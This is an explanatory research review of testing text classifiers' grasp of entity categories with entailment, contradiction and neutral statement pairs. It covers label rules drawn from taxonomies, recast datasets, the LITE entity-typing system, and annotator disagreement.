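# Testing what a text classifier has learned about categories of entities with entailment and contradiction statements

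## What can an entailment statement reveal about a classifier?

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a label from a list. Some classifiers sort whole documents, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. Others sort the names inside a document by what they refer to, such as a person, an organisation or a planet. Developers mostly judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training. A high score means that the classifier's labels agree with human labels on similar texts, but it doesn't show whether the classifier has learned the distinction that the labels name.

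One way to test what a classifier has learned about categories is to give it pairs of short statements and see how it relates them. For example, a model that can distinguish people from other things should treat "Marie Curie is a person" as following from "Marie Curie is a chemist". Deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither is called natural language inference (NLI), and researchers have studied it for about twenty years. Using NLI to test a classifier's categories is less established. No single paper defines the method, and much of the evidence for and against it comes from similar tests on other subjects.

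### Good scores without the distinction

One example is a classifier that sorts the names in news text into person, organisation and place, a standard set of labels that is still in use. *Goldsmith* (2026) describes a way to improve the written definitions that an annotating model uses. It includes a version of this label set that counts companies, banks and committees as organisations and excludes job titles from "person" unless they are part of the name.

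In news text, such a classifier can often rely on the words around a name. A name followed by "aged 54" is nearly always a person, and a name after "shares in" is nearly always a company. A classifier could also do well by memorising which label goes with each famous name. "Marie Curie" is a person in most articles, but it is also a British charity that runs hospices, and a classifier that goes by the name alone will label the charity a person. Language models do make similar mistakes. *Financial Named Entity Recognition* (2025) lists confusions over people whose names are also place names, and over organisations with a person or place in their name.

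Each classifier has to be tested to find out whether it relies on such cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) distinguish between a word being associated with a label in the training data and the trained model using that word. In MultiNLI, a large collection of NLI pairs, "never" is associated with the contradiction label at an odds ratio of 2.86, but this doesn't show that any model uses the word. To test for use, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the suspect pattern while keeping the correct label, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT, a widely used neural network for text, depended on nine of ten patterns, and the related RoBERTa depended on six. On sentiment classification, they found no pattern that the models exploited. None of these tasks concerned entity categories.

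Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave each person either a celebrity's name or a made-up one, and told three commercial language models to label occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone. Some texts, such as one about a person who had just joined a community choir, contained nothing relevant to the labels. On those, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the person had the celebrity's name than when the name was made up. When the text contradicted the celebrity's biography, none of the three models gave the label that matched the biography. Of the unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against the facts would not have flagged them.

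By contrast, *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) concludes from experiments on CoNLL2003, a standard set of news texts with labelled names, that language models do not rely on remembered pairs of name and label. The two results are probably compatible, because news sentences usually contain some evidence of what a name refers to, and Wang and Song saw models rely on memory only where such evidence was missing.

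A statement pair removes most of the contextual clues to an entity's category. "Marie Curie is a chemist" contains no phrase like "aged 54", which suggests a person, or "shares in", which suggests a company. To infer "Marie Curie is a person" from it, a model must use the relation between chemists and people or some cue in the pair's wording.

### The three labels

NLI researchers call the statement that the reader takes as given the premise, and the statement to judge against it the hypothesis. With "Marie Curie is a chemist" as the premise, one hypothesis for each label looks like this:

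| Hypothesis | Expected label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie is a person | entailment | every chemist is a person |
| Marie Curie is an organisation | contradiction | no chemist is an organisation |
| Marie Curie is a parent | neutral | some chemists are parents, others are not |

The labels depend on how the categories are related in a taxonomy, not on the name. In the neutral pair, the hypothesis is true, since Marie Curie had two daughters, but the correct label is still "neutral" because the premise neither implies nor contradicts it. A model that answers "entailment" here may be using what it has stored about Curie, which is the behaviour Wang and Song measured.

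Entailment also depends on the order of the statements. Swapping the premise and hypothesis in the top row changes the label to neutral, because many people are not chemists.

### Strict and loose entailment

The large NLI datasets do not use "follows from" in the logician's sense. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes the stricter senses. Formal entailment depends only on the form of the sentences, so "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the adjectives mean. Semantic entailment holds the meanings of the words fixed and requires the hypothesis to be true in every possible world where the premise is true. Under the semantic definition, two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world where both are true, and a premise is neutral if it is compatible with the hypothesis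 being true and with it being false.

The inference from "chemist" to "person" depends on what the words mean, not on the form of the statements, so it fails if "volcano" replaces "chemist". Even a strict category pair therefore tests word meaning along with inference. It does so only once the test's author has decided which meaning is intended, because "chemist" in British English can also refer to a pharmacy company such as Boots, which is not a person.

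The loose reading of entailment goes back to the first shared NLI task, in 2005, which was called recognising textual entailment and had only two answers, yes and no. *XTE* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2020) repeats the definition from that tradition, in which a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Its example of a generalising pair goes from a dog on a skateboard to an animal on a skateboard, just as chemist generalises to person. The fourth round of the task, in 2008, introduced the three-way choice, and two large datasets then made it the norm.

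*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first of these, SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. Crowdworkers were shown a photo caption and asked to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, "using only the caption and what you know about the world". *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to ten genres of speech and writing to create MultiNLI, or MNLI. Its entailed sentences had to be "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise was true, and "or appropriate" allows many sentences that do not follow logically from the premise.

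Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy". It is a reasonable policy for studying how people use language, but they object that people make systematic reasoning errors, and a model can score well on such data by reproducing them. *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013) instead defines a "strict unambiguous" version of the task that accepts only inferences that follow from the literal wording.

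Strict and looser readings of entailment both label a pair like chemist and person as entailment. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes explicit entailments, which follow from word meaning and syntax, from implied ones, which take a further step such as world knowledge, and puts implied ones at 9.33% of SNLI and 3.68% of MultiNLI. The two readings give different labels when the premise says that Marie Curie is a chemist and the hypothesis is "Marie Curie has studied chemistry". Most annotators would probably accept the hypothesis as entailed, but strictly it is neutral. A test author who uses strict labels to test a model trained on MultiNLI will therefore count some differences of reading as errors.

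Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they refer to the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, and neutral otherwise. The researchers avoided this ambiguity by tying both sentences to the same photo. In an entity pair, the repeated name usually makes it clear that both sentences are about the same entity. But "Marie Curie is a chemist" and "Marie Curie is an organisation" are both true if the name refers to the scientist in the first and the charity in the second, so the test writer has to specify that it refers to the same thing throughout.

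People agree least on the neutral label. When Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements per pair, chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, and all five judges agreed on only 58% of pairs. One likely reason is that the neutral label covers different kinds of cases. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) notes that it includes unrelated statements, inferences that fail for pragmatic reasons, and hypotheses more specific than their premise. "Marie Curie is a parent" introduces a new topic, while "Marie Curie is a radiochemist" makes the premise more specific, and a model might well label one correctly and the other incorrectly.

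### The classifiers in use

Four kinds of model do this sort of work in late 2026.

- A fine-tuned encoder is a fairly small network, such as BERT or its later relative DeBERTa, that developers train further on labelled examples of one task.
- An NLI model is a model trained on premise and hypothesis pairs, like the DeBERTa in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), which returns a probability for each of the three NLI labels.
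- A prompted language model is a general text generator, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, that receives the task and the possible labels as written instructions.
- A typed decision model takes a text and a question with a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text or needing training on the task.

The company TypeSafe released Jev, the best-documented typed decision model, in September 2026. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers from the days after the release and listed classifiers built on NLI models among Jev's precursors. They found no accuracy advantage for Jev's way of reading out an answer over comparable label probabilities from other models.

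None of these four kinds of classifier has replaced the others. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, compared several of them on the same decisions. A fine-tuned DeBERTa needed only 100 to 250 labelled examples to outperform Jev on hate speech, but on CLINC150, a dataset of user requests sorted by intent, it did not clearly outperform Jev even with the full training set. A test of categories is therefore most useful if it works on all four kinds, though only an NLI model normally outputs entailment, contradiction and neutral, and the others' outputs need some translation.

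### Templated tests and activation probes

In a templated test, a researcher writes a sentence with slots, such as "[entity] is a [category]", fills the slots many times, and compares the model's answers with the expected labels. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe template-made data in general as trading natural English for control over exactly what the answer to each item depends on.

To build an activation probe, a researcher records the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, and trains a small classifier to recover some property from them, such as whether a name refers to a person. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it when it answers. A model may also represent the distinction internally and still fail a templated test because the question is worded awkwardly.

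The word "probe" is confusing here because researchers use it both for test statements given to a model and for methods that examine its hidden states. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) lists "negated probes" among consistency checks on language models, then in the next sentence uses "probes" for methods that recover knowledge from hidden states. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture and offers the model only as a hosted service, so outsiders can give it statement pairs but cannot train a probe on its activations.

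### Whether NLI still tells language models apart

Statement pairs can still reveal something about current models, because these models don't answer every NLI question correctly. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and three Mistral models on five NLI benchmarks. Larger models clearly beat smaller ones on every benchmark except αNLI, a test of choosing the more likely explanation, where the middle-sized Llama already reached about 85%. No model scored above 70% on ANLI, whose annotators tried to write pairs that fool models. Scores were mostly poor when the prompt contained no worked examples, and adding one improved them a great deal.

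Madaan and colleagues also read 40 pairs from MultiNLI that the largest Llama got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. Other researchers had gathered 100 human judgements per pair for a subset of MultiNLI, and the majority view differed from the official label for 32% of those pairs. Past a certain point, then, a higher score on such data may mean better agreement with a particular set of annotators.

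All six were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and they are old by late 2026. Newer evidence is patchy. *LOGicalThought* (2025) concluded from scores on contract and biomedical NLI that the standard benchmarks may no longer challenge modern language models. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found room for improvement on mathematical text, in contrast with ordinary language. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, November 2026) reported that instruction-tuned models of only 3 to 9 billion parameters do well on MultiNLI and two related datasets with plain prompts. It added that results for current language models on these datasets are scarce because researchers have turned to broader tests of knowledge and reasoning.

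NLI has survived as a tool for narrow questions. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) uses it to examine how recent models handle a single class of Japanese particles. Li and colleagues took 100 MultiNLI pairs and asked two current systems, Jev and the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B, for the probability that a label applied and, in a separate question, the probability that it did not. The two probabilities should add up to one. Jev missed by 0.08 on average, and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.31 when the researchers read the probability from its first output token. An accuracy score would not have shown this difference.

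A single pair such as chemist and person is so easy that it almost certainly would not distinguish two large models of late 2026. It could still reveal a gap in what a small encoder has learned from a few thousand news sentences. Sets of pairs whose answers must be consistent with each other reveal more about the larger models.

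## How are the statement pairs built and labelled?

A test author chooses the categories first, then the entities and a template, and derives the labels last. Suppose the categories are chemist, person, parent, charity, organisation and planet. These make 30 ordered pairs, since each category can appear in the premise with any of the other five in the hypothesis. The author then picks, say, ten named members of each category, so that every premise is true. With the template "[entity] is a [category]", a short program can turn these choices into 300 statement pairs, with no grammatical adjustment beyond choosing "a" or "an".

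Only the categories affect the labels, so the author makes 30 decisions instead of 300. However, one wrong decision about a pair of categories gives ten statement pairs the same wrong label.

### The label rule

Take an entity e and two categories, A and B. The premise is "e is an A" and the hypothesis is "e is a B". The label is:

- entailment if B subsumes A, meaning that every A is a B (A ⊆ B)
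- contradiction if A and B are disjoint, meaning that nothing is both (A ∩ B = ∅)
- neutral otherwise

The rule works only if A has at least one member. If A is empty, as "unicorn" is, the first two conditions both hold and the rule gives two labels.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Relation between the categories | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie is a chemist | Marie Curie is a person | person subsumes chemist | entailment |
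| Marie Curie is a chemist | Marie Curie is a charity | disjoint | contradiction |
| Marie Curie is a charity | Marie Curie is a person | disjoint | contradiction |
| Marie Curie is a person | Marie Curie is a chemist | chemist is the narrower category | neutral |
| Marie Curie is a chemist | Marie Curie is a parent | partial overlap | neutral |

"Marie Curie is a person" appears as a hypothesis twice, with opposite labels. A model that bases its answer only on what it learned about the name in training, without using the premise, will get one of the two wrong.

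The author still needs to know which categories subsume or exclude each other. One source is an ontology, a formal description of categories and their relations that software can reason over. In *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) built pairs from four ontologies, including Schema.org, a general vocabulary for web data with 894 categories. They used a reasoning program to list every subsumption that follows from the ontology, and expressed each one as a premise "x is a C" and a hypothesis "x is a D".

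Negative pairs were harder to get because ontologies of this kind rest on the open-world assumption, under which a statement that does not follow from the ontology may still be true. In the researchers' example, an ontology records only that paella contains chicken, but paella may also contain chorizo. The researchers therefore settled for "assumed disjointness", which treats two categories as disjoint if declaring them so makes neither impossible and the ontology names no category that falls under both. About half of the negative pairs combine random categories, and the rest combine siblings, which share a parent category. The researchers dropped the neutral label because two categories may be related in the world even when the ontology records no relation between them.

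Without training on the task, RoBERTa-large labelled 61.7% of the Schema.org pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on 128 examples per label, it labelled 92.9% correctly. It is unlikely to have learned each category separately from so few examples, so much of the gain probably came from learning what the task was.

### Recasting existing annotations

Test authors can also turn existing annotations, made for some other purpose, into statement pairs. NLI researchers call this recasting. Oren Glickman's 2006 thesis used the word for how the first shared task drew its sentences from older datasets. People then labelled those pairs by hand.

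White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017), in *Inference is Everything*, independently chose the same word and automated the conversion. In one of their sources, annotators had rated how likely various properties were to hold in a sentence, such as how likely it was that the antibody caused the killing in "The antibody killed the virus". The program kept the sentence as the premise and wrote "The antibody caused the killing to happen" as the hypothesis. It labelled the pair "entailed" if the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5, and "not entailed" if it was lower. Three sources converted this way yielded 312,873 pairs, none of them about entity categories.

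Template sentences can be criticised as monotonous, but White and colleagues argued that variety matters little when the aim is to isolate one kind of inference. They added that hypotheses written by crowdworkers also have regularities, such as in SNLI, where they are on average half as long as the premises. To check the automatic labels, one person read 100 pairs from each dataset and found 85%, 94% and 98% of them correct, compared with 91% for SNLI. With samples that small, only the 85% stands out, and it came from a dataset of paraphrases where the program had to turn graded ratings of meaning into a yes or no.

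Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018), in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, applied recasting to named-entity labels. Their Diverse NLI Collection converts 13 datasets into 570,459 pairs, of which 321,376 come from two corpora where annotators had marked each name's type. The news sentence is the premise, and the hypothesis follows the template "[name] is a [label]". The program inserts the correct label for an entailed pair. For a non-entailed pair, it draws a wrong label in proportion to how often the corpus gives that label to the name. A name that is sometimes a place and sometimes an organisation therefore tends to get whichever of the two is wrong in that sentence, which makes the pair harder than a random label would.

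Unlike the pairs in the table above, these have only two labels, so "not entailed" covers both contradiction and neutral. Their premises are also ordinary sentences, such as "Afghan officials are welcoming the Netherlands' decision", which is paired with "The Netherlands is an event". A model has to infer from the sentence what the name refers to, and it can use contextual clues that a bare category statement lacks. Recasting also carries over patterns from the source corpus. "Hong Kong" occurs 130 times in the training data and is a location every time, which gives a model a cue unrelated to the premise.

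### LITE: choosing a type by entailment

The same format can also be used to classify entities rather than to test a classifier. Li, Yin and Chen (2022), in *Ultra-fine Entity Typing with Indirect Supervision from Natural Language Inference*, built LITE, a system that assigns types to a name, pronoun or noun phrase by scoring one hypothesis per candidate type. Their dataset has more than 10,000 possible types, from "person" down to "boxer", but only about 2,000 hand-labelled training examples. An ordinary classifier treats each type as a number and learns nothing about types it hasn't seen. LITE reads the type as a word, so it can use what the underlying NLI model has learned about that word.

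The sentence is always the premise. The developers tried three forms of hypothesis:

- a taxonomic statement, such as "Jay is a producer"
- a contextual explanation, such as "In this context, career at a company is referring to duration"
- label substitution, which puts the type in place of the entity, so that "He knows how to make a hip-hop record sound good" becomes "Musician knows how to make a hip-hop record sound good"

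The taxonomic statement did best, though only slightly better than the contextual explanation.

LITE starts from RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI. For each sentence s, further training compares a correct type p with a randomly drawn wrong type p′. If H(p) is the hypothesis for type p and ε is the model's entailment score, between 0 and 1, the loss is

L_t = max(0, ε(s, H(p′)) − ε(s, H(p)) + γ)

where γ is a margin, set to 0.1. Suppose that "Jay is a designer" is correct and scores 0.80, while "Jay is a location" scores 0.75. The loss is 0.05, and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the wrong hypothesis is down to 0.70 the loss is zero. The model therefore learns to rank correct types above wrong ones, not to assign them any particular score. At the end it returns every type whose score exceeds a threshold.

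A second loss, for relations between types, has the same form, except that the premise is also a category statement. With "London is a city" as the premise, "London is a location" has to score higher than a hypothesis with a randomly drawn type. This loss has a weight of 0.05 in the total. A category test uses the same kind of pairs, so it would be less informative about LITE than about a classifier that had never seen the format.

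LITE reached an F1 of 50.6 on the test set, against 49.1 for the best earlier system. (F1 combines the share of returned types that are correct with the share of correct types that are returned, here on a scale from 0 to 100.) Without the second loss, LITE scored 49.7. The NLI model alone, with no training on entity types, scored 2.5. When the developers removed 40% of the test types from the training data, LITE scored 32.9 on those types and the earlier system scored 10.8. LITE was slower, taking about 35 seconds per sentence to score 10,000 hypotheses, compared with 0.2 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

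The 2.5 suggests that an NLI model may do badly on category hypotheses without further training. The results are less extreme when there are fewer types to choose from. In a small individual project, *Classification of Named Entities at Varying Granularity with Transformer-Based Natural Language Inference*, Saegert (2023) used the same kind of model and picked the type with the highest entailment score. The model was right 46% of the time on coarse types, and 88% after training on a tenth of the available data at that level. Another version, trained at a middle level of detail on entailed pairs only, fell to 16% on coarse types. Without negative examples, a model can reduce its training loss by answering "entailment" to everything, so a training set for this format needs both entailed and negative pairs.

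### When the label is wrong

The labels are only as accurate as the author's knowledge of the categories and of what each name refers to. Metonymy, the use of a name for something connected with its usual bearer, complicates both. In "the White House said", the name refers to an administration, not a building. Given the premise "The White House is a building" and the hypothesis "The White House is an organisation", the rule gives contradiction because no building is an organisation, but newspaper readers accept both statements. Recast sentences have the same problem. "The Netherlands is an event" is wrong on any reading, but if the program had drawn "organisation", the label would have been debatable, because a government made the decision.

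An author can avoid some of these cases by choosing names with a single common use, or by fixing the kind of thing each slot may hold. *SherLIiC* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2019) fixes the slots for verbs. "Run" implies "lead" when its slots hold a person and a company, and it implies "use" when they hold a computer and a piece of software.

Many entities also belong to several categories at once. Sometimes the categories are nested, as when Mike Tyson is a boxer, a sportsman and a person. Often they overlap without one containing another. For example, one sentence in LITE's test data is about a student who won a swimming medal, and the annotators' types for "her" include athlete, scholar and child, all of which are correct.

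This makes it risky to treat sibling categories as disjoint. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* maps sibling terms to contradiction, on the ground that two of them cannot both be true of the same thing. That holds for cats and dogs but not for chemists and physicists, since Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in each field. Checking for assumed disjointness, as He and colleagues do, would not reliably catch this mistake, because the check looks for a shared subcategory rather than a shared member. If an ontology lists both professions but has no entry such as "chemical physicist", the two count as disjoint.

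Occupations and social roles often overlap, but broad kinds such as person and planet do not. The contradiction pairs an author can be sure of are therefore mostly easy ones. Harder pairs, in which the two categories are close but mutually exclusive, need to be checked by someone who knows the subject.

Missing annotations lead to the same error of treating an absent label as a false one. When LITE's developers added millions of automatically labelled examples, F1 fell from 50.6 to 47.4. One reason they give is that the automatic labels were incomplete. A mention of a film might have only the types "art" and "film", so training could pick "movie" as a wrong type and teach the model to score it low.

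### Membership by degree

The rule also assumes that every entity is either in a category or outside it. Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016), in *HyperLex*, asked more than 600 native English speakers to what degree one thing is a type of another, and collected at least ten ratings for each of 2,616 word pairs. On a scale from 0 to 10, a cat scores 10 as an animal and a dinosaur 8.20. A sandwich scores 10 as a food and a rabbit 5.83. The ratings for "person" are more surprising:

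| Word | Rating as a type of person |
|---|---|
| girl | 9.85 |
| customer | 9.08 |
| poet | 7.78 |
| mayor | 6.67 |
| publisher | 6.03 |
| climber | 5.00 |
| idol | 4.28 |

A cut-off could turn such ratings into labels, but a cut-off of 7 would mean that "Anna is a mayor" does not entail "Anna is a person", even though every mayor is fully a person. The low rating probably reflects typicality, because people asked for an example of a person don't think of a mayor. Vulić and colleagues deliberately did not separate typicality from degree of membership, so the ratings mix the two. Some low ratings may instead come from words with two meanings, since a publisher can be a company and a climber can be a plant.

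Still, if a pair is rated far below 9, an author should find out why before giving it a strict label. Rabbit and food are a hard pair to label, because only some rabbits are food. The dataset leaves out named entities, so its ratings apply only to the categories in a statement pair, not to the names.

### Categories with more than one definition

The correct label for a pair can change when the definition of a category changes. On 24 August 2006, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. A draft from eight days earlier allowed an orbit around any star and did not require a cleared neighbourhood. In ordinary usage, where an exoplanet is a planet of another star, the premise "Proxima b is an exoplanet" entails the hypothesis "Proxima b is a planet". Under the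 final IAU definition, the premise contradicts the hypothesis because exoplanets do not orbit the Sun. Similarly, "Pluto is a dwarf planet" seems from its wording to entail "Pluto is a planet", but the IAU does not count dwarf planets as planets.

An author could state the definition and ask the model to apply it. Allen did something close to this with GPT-4 in October 2023, in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*. He used three definitions of "planet", one from a dictionary and two from the International Astronomical Union. He also used three definitions of "woman": the dictionary's, one based on self-identification from a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms, and the philosopher Sally Haslanger's, which makes social subordination part of the definition. For each definition, he gave GPT-4 the names and short Wikipedia descriptions of 100 entities, half of which belonged to the category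 according to Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each entity, GPT-4 first wrote an argument and then answered "positive" or "negative".

Agreement with Wikidata was very high for all six definitions, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.92 to 0.96. Allen traced 12 of the 18 errors to Wikidata and six to GPT-4, though this was one person's judgement and several entities were counted more than once. One of these entities was a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass, that Wikidata had listed as a planet. GPT-4 rejected it under all three definitions.

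The solar system has only eight planets, so at least 42 of the 50 positive examples cannot satisfy the final IAU definition. GPT-4 was told to use "only the information in the above definition", but it rejected only one of them and accepted at least 41 objects that the definition rules out. The kappa of 0.96 therefore shows that GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata's broader use of "planet", not that it applied the stated definition. Newer models may follow a stated definition more closely, but an author who puts one in the premise should include entities on which it disagrees with ordinary usage. Otherwise the test cannot show which of the two the model used.

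### The mixed neutral label

Labelling a pair neutral whenever it is neither entailment nor contradiction makes neutral a leftover category. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* attributes some of the spurious patterns that models learn to the mix of pairs in this category. The paper's system sorts the relations between words in the two sentences into four groups. A hypothesis word that is equivalent to or more general than a premise word suggests entailment, a word with an opposed meaning suggests contradiction, and a more specific word suggests neutral. The fourth group is for words with no recorded relation, which do not suggest any label.

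For category pairs, at least three cases hide under neutral:

- The hypothesis has the narrower category, as with person and chemist.
- The categories partly overlap, as with chemist and parent.
- The author does not know how the categories are related, or the ontology does not record it.

Only the first two types of neutral pair reflect facts about the categories. The third reflects a gap in the author's information, so a pair of that type may turn out to be an entailment or a contradiction and is better left out. A model that treats entailment as mere similarity will get person and chemist wrong but may have no trouble with chemist and parent. Recording the type of each neutral pair takes no extra work when the labels come from a taxonomy, and it lets the author count the errors for each type separately.

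### What several annotators can repair

Asking several people to label each pair catches many of these mistakes. With five annotators, one is likely to know that Curie was also a physicist, or to notice that a name has a second use. Comparing their labels also shows which pairs are open to dispute, and there may be many.

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people relabel each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral, with an explanation and a confidence rating. All five agreed on 105 pairs (47%), four of the five agreed on 68, and the remaining 52 were more divided. The majority chose entailment for 31 pairs. The researchers had selected the pairs to study how labels change when a photo replaces the caption, so these shares may not hold for neutral pairs in general.

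Annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed, so guessing was not the main cause of the disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 6, mean confidence was 4.67 for pairs that split three to two, compared with 5.39 for unanimous pairs. Annotators could also choose the same label for different reasons. In 157 of the 850 comparisons that the researchers examined, they kept their label but gave a new reason for it when they judged the photo instead of the caption.

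Annotators still disagree when the instructions are stricter. Schmitt and Schütze asked whether the hypothesis was "certain" given the premise, and at least five people judged each of 3,985 pairs. They were unanimous on 53% of the pairs, and two people dissented from the majority on 19.6%. Dissent was more common where the majority chose entailment, which suggests that some annotators took "certain" more strictly than others. These pairs tested relations such as annexing and taking control, while those in SNLI described everyday scenes. People would almost certainly agree more often about pairs involving categories such as chemist and person, but none of these studies measured this.

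For a templated test, an author could save effort by having people judge the category pairs instead of the finished statements. Five people judging 30 category pairs would make 150 judgements, compared with 1,500 if they judged all the statement pairs. The question could be as simple as "Can anything be both a chemist and a physicist?" This would catch categories wrongly treated as mutually exclusive, but not a name shared by two entities, so the names need a separate check.

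The test's author has to choose which definition of a category to use and whether entailment is strict or loose, and publish those choices with the labels. Adding annotators cannot settle the definition. A majority would probably call an exoplanet a planet, but that reflects how people use the word and does not make the IAU's definition wrong. Adding annotators also cannot correct a mistake that most of them share, or decide between strict and loose entailment if the instructions leave that open. If informed annotators still disagree once these choices are made, the author can drop the pair or keep the full spread of their answers. Keeping only the majority label would count a model as wrong for giving an answer that two out of five careful readers also gave.

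## How can a classifier not trained on entailment answer a pair?

A classifier that sorts names into person, organisation and place can only output one of those labels, not "entails", and it usually has no way to take in two statements and compare them. A tester therefore has to add a step that produces an NLI answer, and a wrong answer may come from that step rather than the classifier.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, faced this problem with sentiment. They tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained with only two labels, positive and negative, and counted a probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as neutral. On short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", BERT failed 94.6% of the time and RoBERTa 81.8%, while three commercial services failed at most 7.6%. The two models had not been trained to produce middling probabilities, so their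 failures probably came more from the added rule than from errors in interpreting the sentences.

Testers have four main ways to get an answer to a statement pair:

| Method | Input | Output | What a failure could mean, apart from a missing distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an NLI model as the classifier | both statements | a probability for each NLI label | the model learned a looser reading of entailment |
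| Compare separate answers | one statement at a time | the classifier's usual labels | the statements look nothing like its training texts |
| Train a new layer | the encoder's numbers for both statements | an NLI label | the new layer is too simple or had too few examples |
| Ask a general model | both statements and a question | text, or a probability for each option | the model handles that form of question badly |

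### Using an NLI model as the classifier

An NLI model can answer a statement pair directly, and it can also classify texts. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) wrote one hypothesis per label, such as "this text is about sports" or "this text expresses anger", and picked the label with the highest entailment score. LITE later did the same for entities. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. Since the same model does both jobs, a category test that uses statement pairs examines the classifier itself.

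To turn the scores into label probabilities, let zᵢ be the entailment score for label i. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) gives this formula for a model of the same family:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a positive number called the temperature, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. With T = 1 and scores of 2, 1 and −1 for person, organisation and planet, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If all three scores were 7 points lower, the probabilities would be the same, even though the scores would then indicate little support for any of the hypotheses. A probability of 0.71 for "person" therefore means that "person" scored higher than the other labels, not that the text entails the "person" hypothesis.

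The formula also scores labels against each other, which is wrong for labels such as chemist and person, since both can apply to the same entity. In such cases, a tester can instead accept every label whose own score passes a threshold. For a statement pair, the tester should skip the comparison across labels and use the model's three NLI probabilities (entailment, neutral and contradiction) for that pair.

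In Yin and colleagues' experiments, a combination of three NLI models with no training on the task assigned 45.7% of questions from Yahoo's question-and-answer site to the right one of ten topics. A classifier trained on Wikipedia's categories got 52.1% right. Replacing a label with its dictionary definition usually lowered accuracy, and for one of the models it fell from 44.9% to 14.5% on the topics. This is some evidence that the model doesn't work from the meaning of the label, though the definitions were clumsy. For example, "sports" was defined as "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition".

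Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, questioned whether entailment has much to do with such scores. They ran the same tasks with a BERT model that had no NLI training. BERT's original training included predicting whether two sentences came from neighbouring places in a document, and they used that prediction instead of an entailment score. With the hypothesis placed before the text, this model got 53.1% on the Yahoo topics, compared with 49.1% for their best model trained on MultiNLI. It also scored higher on requests to a voice assistant, with 81.3% compared with 77.6%. NLI models trained on other data did better on emotions and emergencies, though every model scored poorly there.

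A model that detects only whether two sentences belong together could classify text well by topic but have no basis for labeling the pairs chemist–person and person–chemist differently.

Ma and colleagues also trained five BERT models on MultiNLI with different settings and random starting points. The models' accuracy ranged only from 90.0% to 90.8% on MultiNLI, but from 26.9% to 50.2% on the Yahoo topics. Shuffling the input words had little effect on accuracy, with a MultiNLI model gaining 1.6 points on the Yahoo topics and losing 6.4 on film-review sentiment. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that the models rely on shallow word patterns. However, only 55% of the individual Yahoo predictions stayed the same after shuffling, so word order affected many answers without improving accuracy on those topics.

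In *A weakly supervised textual entailment approach to zero-shot text classification*, Pàmies, Llop and colleagues (2023) report that late in training, RoBERTa got better at judging pairs but worse at classifying papers from unseen subjects. They paired abstracts of scientific papers with sentences that named a correct or incorrect subject, and trained the model to tell which sentences the abstract "entailed". An earlier version from the training run judged 96.1% of these pairs correctly and chose the right subject for 53.9% of papers from 52 subjects it had not seen. By the end of training, these figures were 98.0% and 48.8%. Pàmies and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract doesn't really entail a sentence about its subject, so the result may show overtraining on the known subjects more than anything about NLI.

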